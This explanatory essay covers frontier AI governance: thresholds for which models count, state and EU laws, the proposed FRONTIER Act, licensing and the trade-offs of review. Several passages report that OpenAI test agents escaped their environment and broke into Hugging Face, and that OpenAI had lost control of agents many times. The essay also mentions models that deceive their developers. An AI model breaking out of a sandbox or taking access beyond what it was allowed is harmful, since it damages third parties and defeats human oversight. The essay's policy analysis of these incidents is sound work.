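# Governing frontier AI: rules, standards and institutions, national and international

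## What is frontier AI, and why might it need its own rules?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI programs mostly did one job, such as filtering spam. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Frontier AI governance concerns the rules for those companies and the people who enforce them.

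Researchers disagree about what puts a model at the frontier. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The definition includes models that only might be dangerous because a developer has to take some precautions before anyone knows what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, also ranks models against one another,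 and lists models from eight American and Chinese companies for March 2025.

Defining the frontier by rank and defining it by danger can give different results as models age. A model that falls two years behind the leaders is no longer at the frontier by rank, but it can still do everything it could at release. Rank is easier to observe than danger, however, and "frontier model" ordinarily means a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

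### From training to release

A developer begins building one of these models by training it, which means adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also called weights) until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anderljung and colleagues note that overall performance has tended to rise smoothly with compute. A developer also has to plan its compute in advance, so a regulator can use the figure to spot a likely frontier model before it exists. This is the earliest point at which an outsider could step in. A government could ask for notice of the training run, a risk assessment, or proof that the weights are protected from theft. A run can take several months, and developers commonly save copies of the model partway through, which outside testers could also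 examine.

The next step is evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how reliably it does what its developer intends. Outside experts can take part, but only as much as the developer allows. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies usually grant access to non-public information under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Around the same time, the company starts to use the model itself, for instance to write code or run experiments. This use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. It is the hardest stage for outsiders to see, because there is no product and there are no customers to complain about it. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that internal use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it, and that some models might never be sold. A regulator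 who waits for release will miss those models, so a regulator or auditor needs a right to inspect the company.

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows it to restrict or withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run and that the developer cannot recall. A government could require permission before either kind of release. Afterwards it could collect incident reports and, if the developer still controls the model, order its withdrawal. Checks are still needed after release because users fine-tune models (train them further on their own data) and connect them to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months.

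### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, programs in which a model acts over many steps without a person approving each one, got out of an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models under reduced safeguards, and a research model it had not released outside the company was the main cause of the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, with roughly two and a half days of activity inside the company's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Up to 700 agents took part, according to the Finnish outlet ETN in *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.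 The damage was small for an attack of that size, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets with apparent links to the tests.

Who knew what, and when, has turned out to matter more for governance than the damage. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI later traced the agents' behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack. In the weeks before the attack, the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a reconstruction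 from OpenAI's conference talk, that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. So for several days neither company knew whose agents had carried out the attack.

OpenAI then asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the event. They published 91 pages of analysis, but OpenAI had limited them to 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported, which excluded the first signs in May and anything after the attack.

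California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had by then disclosed 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK, which adds that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Less is publicly known about one of the incidents, the Australian Medicare case, named after the country's public health insurance scheme. California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

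Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests of their models. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that California was singling out his company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether or not this objection helps OpenAI in court, it supports making rules for the whole industry, because a lawsuit against one company does not change how the others test their models.

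### The case for special rules

Supporters of special rules usually begin with harm to third parties. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a decision an externality. A developer deciding how much to spend on a secure test environment will count its own possible losses, but it has less reason to count those of other companies whose computers its agents might reach.

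Only the developer sees the training process, the test results and the internal incidents, and it chooses how much to publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 is an example, if California's figures are correct. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive and points to its technical reports and the independent analysis it commissioned, though it also chose to make those disclosures.

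Another argument for rules is that competition can discourage safety testing. A developer that spends three extra months on testing bears the whole cost of the delay and can lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. Each developer may then test less than it would like to, and a common rule would let all of them slow down without losing ground to one another. The reasoning is sound, if limited, but the July attack is weak evidence for it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He has not yet proved that, and a company can neglect safety even without pressure from rivals.

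Finally, the technology moves faster than legislatures and courts. Anderljung and colleagues describe abilities that appeared suddenly as language models grew, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute this. They have stronger evidence that capabilities spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week, in breach of Meta's terms. A legal remedy a year later could punish such a leak but not undo it. However, rapid change also makes detailed rules go out of date, which complicates the case for regulation.

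### The case that existing law is enough

Opponents reply that the law already forbids most of what people fear from frontier AI. Companies are liable for harm they cause through negligence, consumer law prohibits deception, and breaking into computers is a crime. States are using these laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive over allegedly deceptive practices (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). At least eight states had cases pending over the company's chatbot by November 2026.

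California's suit over the July attack is the best test of this position so far. The state relies on two general laws. Its Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so OpenAI's public assurances about safe testing could be evidence of deception. Public nuisance law covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation, the surrender of profits, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order could matter far more than the penalties. If he wins, he will have applied a general statute to a developer's internal testing, which many people assumed only a dedicated AI law could regulate. Bommasani and colleagues also lend the position some support. They write that once authorities have a system for reporting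 harmful events, existing regulators may be able to deal with many of the risks it uncovers without new powers specific to AI.

The same lawsuit also shows where existing law is weak. Bonta filed it four months after the attack. He needed subpoenas to learn what had happened, and he complains that OpenAI answered them mostly with public material and redacted messages. Criminal law also fits the case badly, because it usually depends on what a person intended. Hugging Face's chief executive said publicly that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and OpenAI describes dangerous actions "that no human directed" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Existing law therefore looks strongest where a company has misled people or injured someone who can sue. It does much less to inform officials in advance or to prevent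 a harm too large for anyone to compensate.

In November 2025, a coalition of 36 state attorneys general asked Congress to leave states free both to use existing laws and to devise new approaches to AI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They were defending their own powers against a federal override, so they had a stake in the outcome.

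The other objection is that new rules protect incumbents. Paperwork, audits and lawyers cost a large company a small share of its revenue but may keep a newcomer out altogether. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and they suggest subsidies for smaller firms. Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which might benefit from such rules. However, the most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023, and a start-up with that much money can probably afford to comply. The objection has more force against rules that cover models well below the frontier, or that burden those who publish open-weight models. Hugging Face needed such a model in July. According to ETN, its co-founder Thomas Wolf told an audience in Helsinki that the safety restrictions of closed models had blocked the analysis of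 the attack, so the company switched to an open model that it could adapt and run itself.

### What a set of rules would consist of

Debates about AI often confuse rules, technical standards and institutions. A rule obliges someone to do something. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to do or measure something, and is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. An institution is a body with staff and a task, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models for the British government. In practice, the three depend on each other. Under European product-safety law, a statute may require a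 product to be "sufficiently robust". Engineers then write a standard that defines the phrase in measurable terms, and someone has to check the product.

Any regime for governing frontier AI has to set goals, gather information, check what developers claim, enforce the rules and respond to emergencies. Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks that cover most of these tasks.

The first is standard setting. Governments would bring together developers, safety researchers, academics and consumer representatives to agree on standards for safe development, and would update those standards often. The proposed minimum is that developers assess each model for dangerous capabilities and controllability, let outside experts examine it, base the decision to release it on the risks found, and keep monitoring it afterwards. At the highest risk level, where a developer cannot reduce a severe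 risk with enough confidence, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

The second block is registration and reporting, which the paper calls regulatory visibility. Regulators can ask or require companies to disclose information, audit them directly or through third parties, and protect employees who report dangers. Collecting sensitive details is also risky, since a leak from the regulator could help thieves or rivals, so the paper recommends that officials gather only what they clearly need.

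The third block is enforcement, with options that run from mild to severe. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, though the paper says this would probably be insufficient. A supervisory authority could name offenders, fine them or shut them out of the market. A government could also require a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one. The paper reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities and describes it as potentially excessive for the models of 2023.

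This scheme gives less attention to emergencies. It calls for companies to report serious accidents and to be able to withdraw a released model at short notice. Withdrawal would not have helped in July 2026, because the main model involved had never been on the market and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

The paper also warns that regulating too early can lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden research that would make models safer, and leave an understaffed regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. It concedes that its own definition of a frontier model is too imprecise to use in regulation.

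## Which models and companies should the rules cover?

A company must be able to tell whether a law applies to it, so a statute needs a threshold, a measurable line above which a duty applies. Legislators could base the threshold on the computing used to develop a model, the capabilities the model shows in tests, the size of the company, or how the model is used. The frontier AI laws of the European Union and the American states all start with computing.

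### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance from two numbers, by a rule of thumb:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. Training a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

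That is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider then has extra duties, but can argue that the model is an exception. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces to California's example.

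The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, while California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry estimates that this later training accounts for 10 to 20 percent of total training compute. At 20 percent, the model above would reach 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, still below California's threshold. At 40 percent, it would reach 10^26 FLOP.

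Developers and regulators also have to agree on what other compute to count. One common shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger "teacher". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher's compute, along with repeated and discarded work, because developers could otherwise leave much of the process out of the total. California's definition does not mention teacher models. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that lawmakers dropped that clause in March 2026.

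A more basic problem is that compute has become a worse guide to capability. Caputo (2025) explains that it worked well while developers made progress mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because the size of the run roughly predicted what the model could do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improve when it has more time to work on a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer questions.

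### How a fixed line ages

Developers also learn to do more with the same amount of compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level every year. A tenfold drop then takes log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025 would need only 10^25 by early 2027, well below California's threshold. After another 2.1 years it would need 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold.

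Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that it had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a tenfold drop would take about 2.2 years, with a range of 1.4 to 3.9. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for skill at hacking or biology may fall at a different rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the pace had reached about fourfold a year, which would cut the time for a tenfold drop to 1.7 years.

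A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more models cross it, including some well behind the leaders. Critics raised this objection to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and its drafters responded by limiting it to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that an agency with few experts would spend its time on the wrong models. They have a point if the rules are meant to uncover new dangers, but old models keep their dangerous abilities, so covering them is not always a mistake.

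LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded in 2025 that lawmakers need some threshold, but that any threshold will become obsolete, so definitions should be quick and easy to update. California chose a slower process for SB 53. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed that power and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature would still have to pass them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute and revenue meet all of these criteria better than measured capability does.

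### Capability and use

A capability threshold is based directly on what makes a model dangerous, such as the ability to give a novice practical help with a biological weapon. Testers can check for such abilities only once the model exists, or at best partway through training. They will miss abilities that their tests fail to bring out, or that appear only when users connect the model to other tools. They may also flag a harmless model that does well in biology exams but would be little use in a laboratory.

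Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Their most serious objection is that if a company came under the law only after finding something dangerous in its model, it would have a reason not to look. This matters because the public depends heavily on developers' own tests.

This objection is weaker if capability only adds models to a list based on another test. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. Ball and Ramakrishnan cautiously accept that clear evidence of a highly dangerous capability could bring a developer under the rules. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would instead use capability to narrow the list. It sets out several measures of scale,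 such as $500 million in annual AI research spending or 10^26 FLOP, and also requires a frontier capability.

Rules based on use apply when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring or lending. They can cover an old or small model that a compute threshold would miss, but usually only after the model is released. They can also cover a very wide range of activities. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI affecting people's access to jobs, insurance or health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was so broad that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm.

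The bigger weakness of such rules, though, is that they miss some frontier risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had used the main model involved. And if training has made a model prone to deceiving people, its users would find it hard to notice.

### The size of the company

California combines its compute threshold with a test of company size. Any company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. A company can find its revenue in its accounts before it trains anything, and outsiders can often check the figure.

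Revenue is a poor measure of a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing. Such a company would have only the lighter duties in California. A small AI team inside a large retail group would count as large, because the statute counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. But because it also counts affiliates' revenue, a company cannot escape the heavier duties by moving its researchers into a subsidiary without sales.

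New York's original act covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. That test would have covered a laboratory without sales. The March 2026 amendment replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The change gave companies the same rule in two large states but reduced the New York law's coverage.

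Anthropic's June 2026 framework uses both kinds of measure. It would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has since sent members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. The rules would cover Anthropic but not its smaller rivals, which partly answers the complaint that large companies want rules to keep newcomers out. A laboratory with no sales and a research budget of $900 million would still be exempt.

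| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue, for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's framework | "Very large" models | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research | Proposal |
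| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | Over $1 billion AI research and development | Proposal |

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the model test. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI to banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to approve each one separately.

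They point out that some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might own a model that acts skilfully on its own but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. The two could be dangerous together. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also do more damage than one large model, even if each falls below a compute threshold. This last example looks less speculative now than when the paper appeared, because a year later up to 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

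Rules that cover the company also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer could report at fixed intervals on any major capability or dangerous tendency it had found, and separately when it made a big decision between those reports.

The approach is most useful for internal deployment, because a company's spending brings it under the law whether or not it releases anything. California's law partly covers internal deployment. Under the statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company's status depends on training a model, not selling one, and large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But that duty covers only their frontier models, so it would not apply if a developer internally ran hundreds of copies of a smaller model trained with less than 10^26 operations. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,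 Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 a panel convened by Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. That figure would cover activity across the whole company.

A developer might try to evade a spending test by dividing its budget among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious.

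A $1 billion test would not cover a company with a modest budget, even if it built a dangerous model and published the weights. Such a company could soon do so. At the threefold rate above, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $50 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer beyond making infrastructure more resilient and perhaps restricting who may possess such models, though they fear such restrictions would threaten personal liberty. California's SB 53 also includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

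LawAI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to tests of the developer alone. Judging by the erosion figures, this approach would probably not solve the problem for long either, because the small company's model would eventually fall below the compute threshold too. A company test is better for overseeing what the leading companies do internally, and it gives officials perhaps two years to learn from them before others catch up. Dangerous models from small companies require a different tool, such as a power to designate a particular model however much it cost to train.

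Releasing a model's weights openly does not in itself exempt it from these laws. In California, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights counts. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The laws leave a gap for open-weight models from developers below the thresholds.

### When someone else modifies the model

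A start-up could download an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tune it with a ten-thousandth as many. It would then have a very capable model, but on the most natural reading of SB 53 it would not be a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". The original developer remains responsible for what it published and has to report again when it releases a substantially modified version of its own, but the statute does not make it responsible for changes made by others.

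Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider in their own right if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the worked example, that means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a dollar threshold instead. It would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

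Both tests measure effort, but a harmful change can take very little. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it. Colorado's SB 205 of 2024, which concerns discrimination by AI systems, takes a different approach. It places duties on anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system, especially where the change creates a new risk of discrimination, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. A frontier law could similarly hold people responsible if they remove safeguards, however little compute they use. It would still be hard to enforce against someone who does so anonymously on a rented computer.

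## Should the law require disclosure, outside testing or permission to release?

A law can regulate the companies it covers through six main instruments. From weakest to strongest, these are published safety frameworks, incident reports, mandatory audits, testing before release, a power to halt a model, and licensing, which forbids release without prior permission. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, contains four of the six, so its text is a good guide to how they would work together.

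Suppose that a week before launch, testers at a large developer find that its new model can break into well-defended corporate networks without human help. They have told nobody outside the company.

### A dangerous model, a week before launch

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish a framework and follow it. It would also have to publish a report on each new model, including the results of its risk assessments, before or at release. The regulator would therefore know in advance what the developer had promised to test, but might not learn the results until launch day. If the model reached a danger level at which the framework ruled out release, the Attorney General could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation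 per day. If the framework allowed release with some safeguards, the launch would be lawful. The developer could also loosen its framework in the week of the launch, provided it still met the official minimum requirements, because the bill allows 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification.

Incident reporting does not help here either, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The bill's list of critical safety incidents covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It does not cover a dangerous ability found in a test. If the model had also escaped from its test environment, the developer would have had 72 hours, until Thursday, to tell the Commerce Department. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a longer list that includes dangerous cyber capabilities, according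 to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and it might well cover this model. Under either list, the 72 hours start only when the developer realises what has happened, so the rule would not have made OpenAI notice the warning signs before the July attack any sooner.

The bill provides for two kinds of audit. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, possibly months after the launch. The very largest developers would also have to hire a private auditor, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge continuously whether their safeguards were good enough. This auditor could ask for unredacted records and question staff, so it might learn of the discovery on Monday. If it decided that its last favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report, and the report could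 arrive on launch day. If it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but it could not stop the launch itself.

The law could require someone outside the company to test a model before customers can use it. Government testers might find the cyber capability before the developer does. If the law requires only the test, officials can warn the developer, which might then block hacking requests or limit the model to vetted customers. If release also depends on the result, the system is close to licensing. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

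Under a power to halt, a developer may release a model unless the government stops it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model after a preliminary determination that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The routes to such harm listed in the bill include giving people help with a cyber weapon that they could not find publicly. If the auditor referred the model on Thursday, the Secretary could stop Monday's launch, and could do so without advance notice if the danger was too close to allow any.

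This first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding. Both could cover use inside the company as well as release. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final, so a company could be bound by the first order for up to 45 days before a judge looked at its case.

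This power depends on someone telling the Secretary in time. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need the continuous auditor. If a smaller developer made the same discovery, the Secretary would have the same power but might not know there was a reason to use it.

The government has already halted frontier models without such a law. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two of its models from 12 to 30 June 2026 under export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The FRONTIER Act would bar every federal official, including the president, from using other laws to restrict a model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would narrow the government's powers, but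 the Act would also give the Secretary a clearer one.

A licence would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it, so the developer could not lawfully launch if officials did nothing. The developer would have to apply and submit its test results, so the regulator would learn of the cyber capability unless a dishonest developer left it out. The FRONTIER Act does not license models. Large developers would have to register every year, name their owners and pay a fee, but officials could not refuse to register them on safety grounds.

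### Evidence first

The serious argument for the weaker instruments began with the 2025 California report by Bommasani and colleagues. They note that early choices about a technology tend to stick, as happened with the internet, so a bad early rule can last for decades. But some harms from powerful AI may be irreversible, so waiting for certainty is dangerous too. They therefore propose "evidence-generating policy", which means rules that protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, collect reports of harm, and make developers publish information. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules. The report counts modelling, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, so legislators would not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

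In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors called this problem an evidence dilemma and presented California's SB 53 as a way to ease it. The law lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that government bodies can check their claims. After a few years of such disclosures, a legislature might know how often developers find a dangerous capability shortly before launch, and how often they launch anyway. Nobody outside the companies knows this now. At least four people worked on both the Carnegie report and the California one, so the Carnegie report is not independent support for the other. One of the four, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since moved to Anthropic, and one of the Carnegie report's advisers, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI.

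One objection to disclosure rules is that they don't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A developer could announce at launch that its model can break into company networks, and attackers could start using it that day. Supporters can reply that published promises are enforceable if the law requires companies to keep them, and that customers may avoid a company whose reports look bad. Both effects are real but may be too weak. A company at the $5 billion line earns about $4.6 million a day, so the FRONTIER Act's top penalty for a single violation of its disclosure rules would cost it about a fifth of its revenue while the violation lasted. An injunction would have more effect if a court granted it in time.

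Disclosure laws are also easier to pass than stricter rules. American states have passed modest laws that mirror what companies already do, while the strictest proposals have failed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. In Congress, Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. But that support is a poor measure of how much danger such rules prevent.

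The Carnegie paper says that SB 53 should not be the last word. Its argument is a good reason to begin with disclosure and hold off on detailed technical rules, but a much weaker reason to deny officials an emergency power. A power that officials rarely use does little to lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and it lets them act on evidence that arrives a week before launch.

### The case for and against licensing

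The best reason to require a licence is that some releases cannot be undone. If the developer in the example published the model's weights, an order to withdraw the model the next day would achieve very little. Under a licence, the check happens before release. The developer, which has test results the regulator lacks, must also show that the model is safe enough. Licensing also eases the competitive pressure to skip tests.

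A licensing review delays useful models along with dangerous ones, and this particular model might also help companies find and repair flaws in their own networks. Licensing can also entrench large firms, which can afford to wait while a newcomer runs out of money. Congress could limit licensing to the biggest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its heaviest duties, but a smaller company could then release a dangerous model without a licence.

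The third problem is that regulators may not be able to judge whether a model's safeguards are acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, they are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Nobody has an established method for that calculation. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) describes the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as young, and Anthropic has as much experience of it as almost anyone. The bill would also give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the office's other jobs, including reviewing incident reports, licensing auditors and advising on emergency orders. If the same office also had to approve every frontier model, it might approve them all without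 proper review or delay them all.

Licensing would also give the government power over companies it dislikes. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026, four months before the suspension of its models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Whether or not those decisions were justified, a developer waiting for a licence would be careful about criticising the people who grant it. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this danger, though they would make licensing slower.

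### When is a review worth the delay?

A simple formula can make the trade-off clearer. A review pays when

chance of disaster × harm × share averted > cost of delay

The figures in this example are invented. A disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a review would avert half of the expected harm. The review takes 40 days and each day of delay costs $20 million, so the total cost is $0.8 billion. The review is worth that cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.16 percent. It saves $0.5 billion on average if the chance is 0.1 percent, and $1 billion if the chance is 0.2 percent.

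So two people could disagree about the review only because one puts the chance at one in a thousand and the other at one in five hundred. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. Baker Botts noted that, as of November 2026, no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. There is therefore no record of disasters from which to calculate a rate.

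The other numbers matter just as much. The turning point rises to 0.8 percent if the regulator averts only a tenth of the harm, or to 0.32 percent if the review takes 80 days. If the harm is only $1 billion, the property damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe, the review would not pay for itself on these figures even if disaster were certain. The case for a long review therefore depends on much larger disasters, or on the deaths a disaster would cause.

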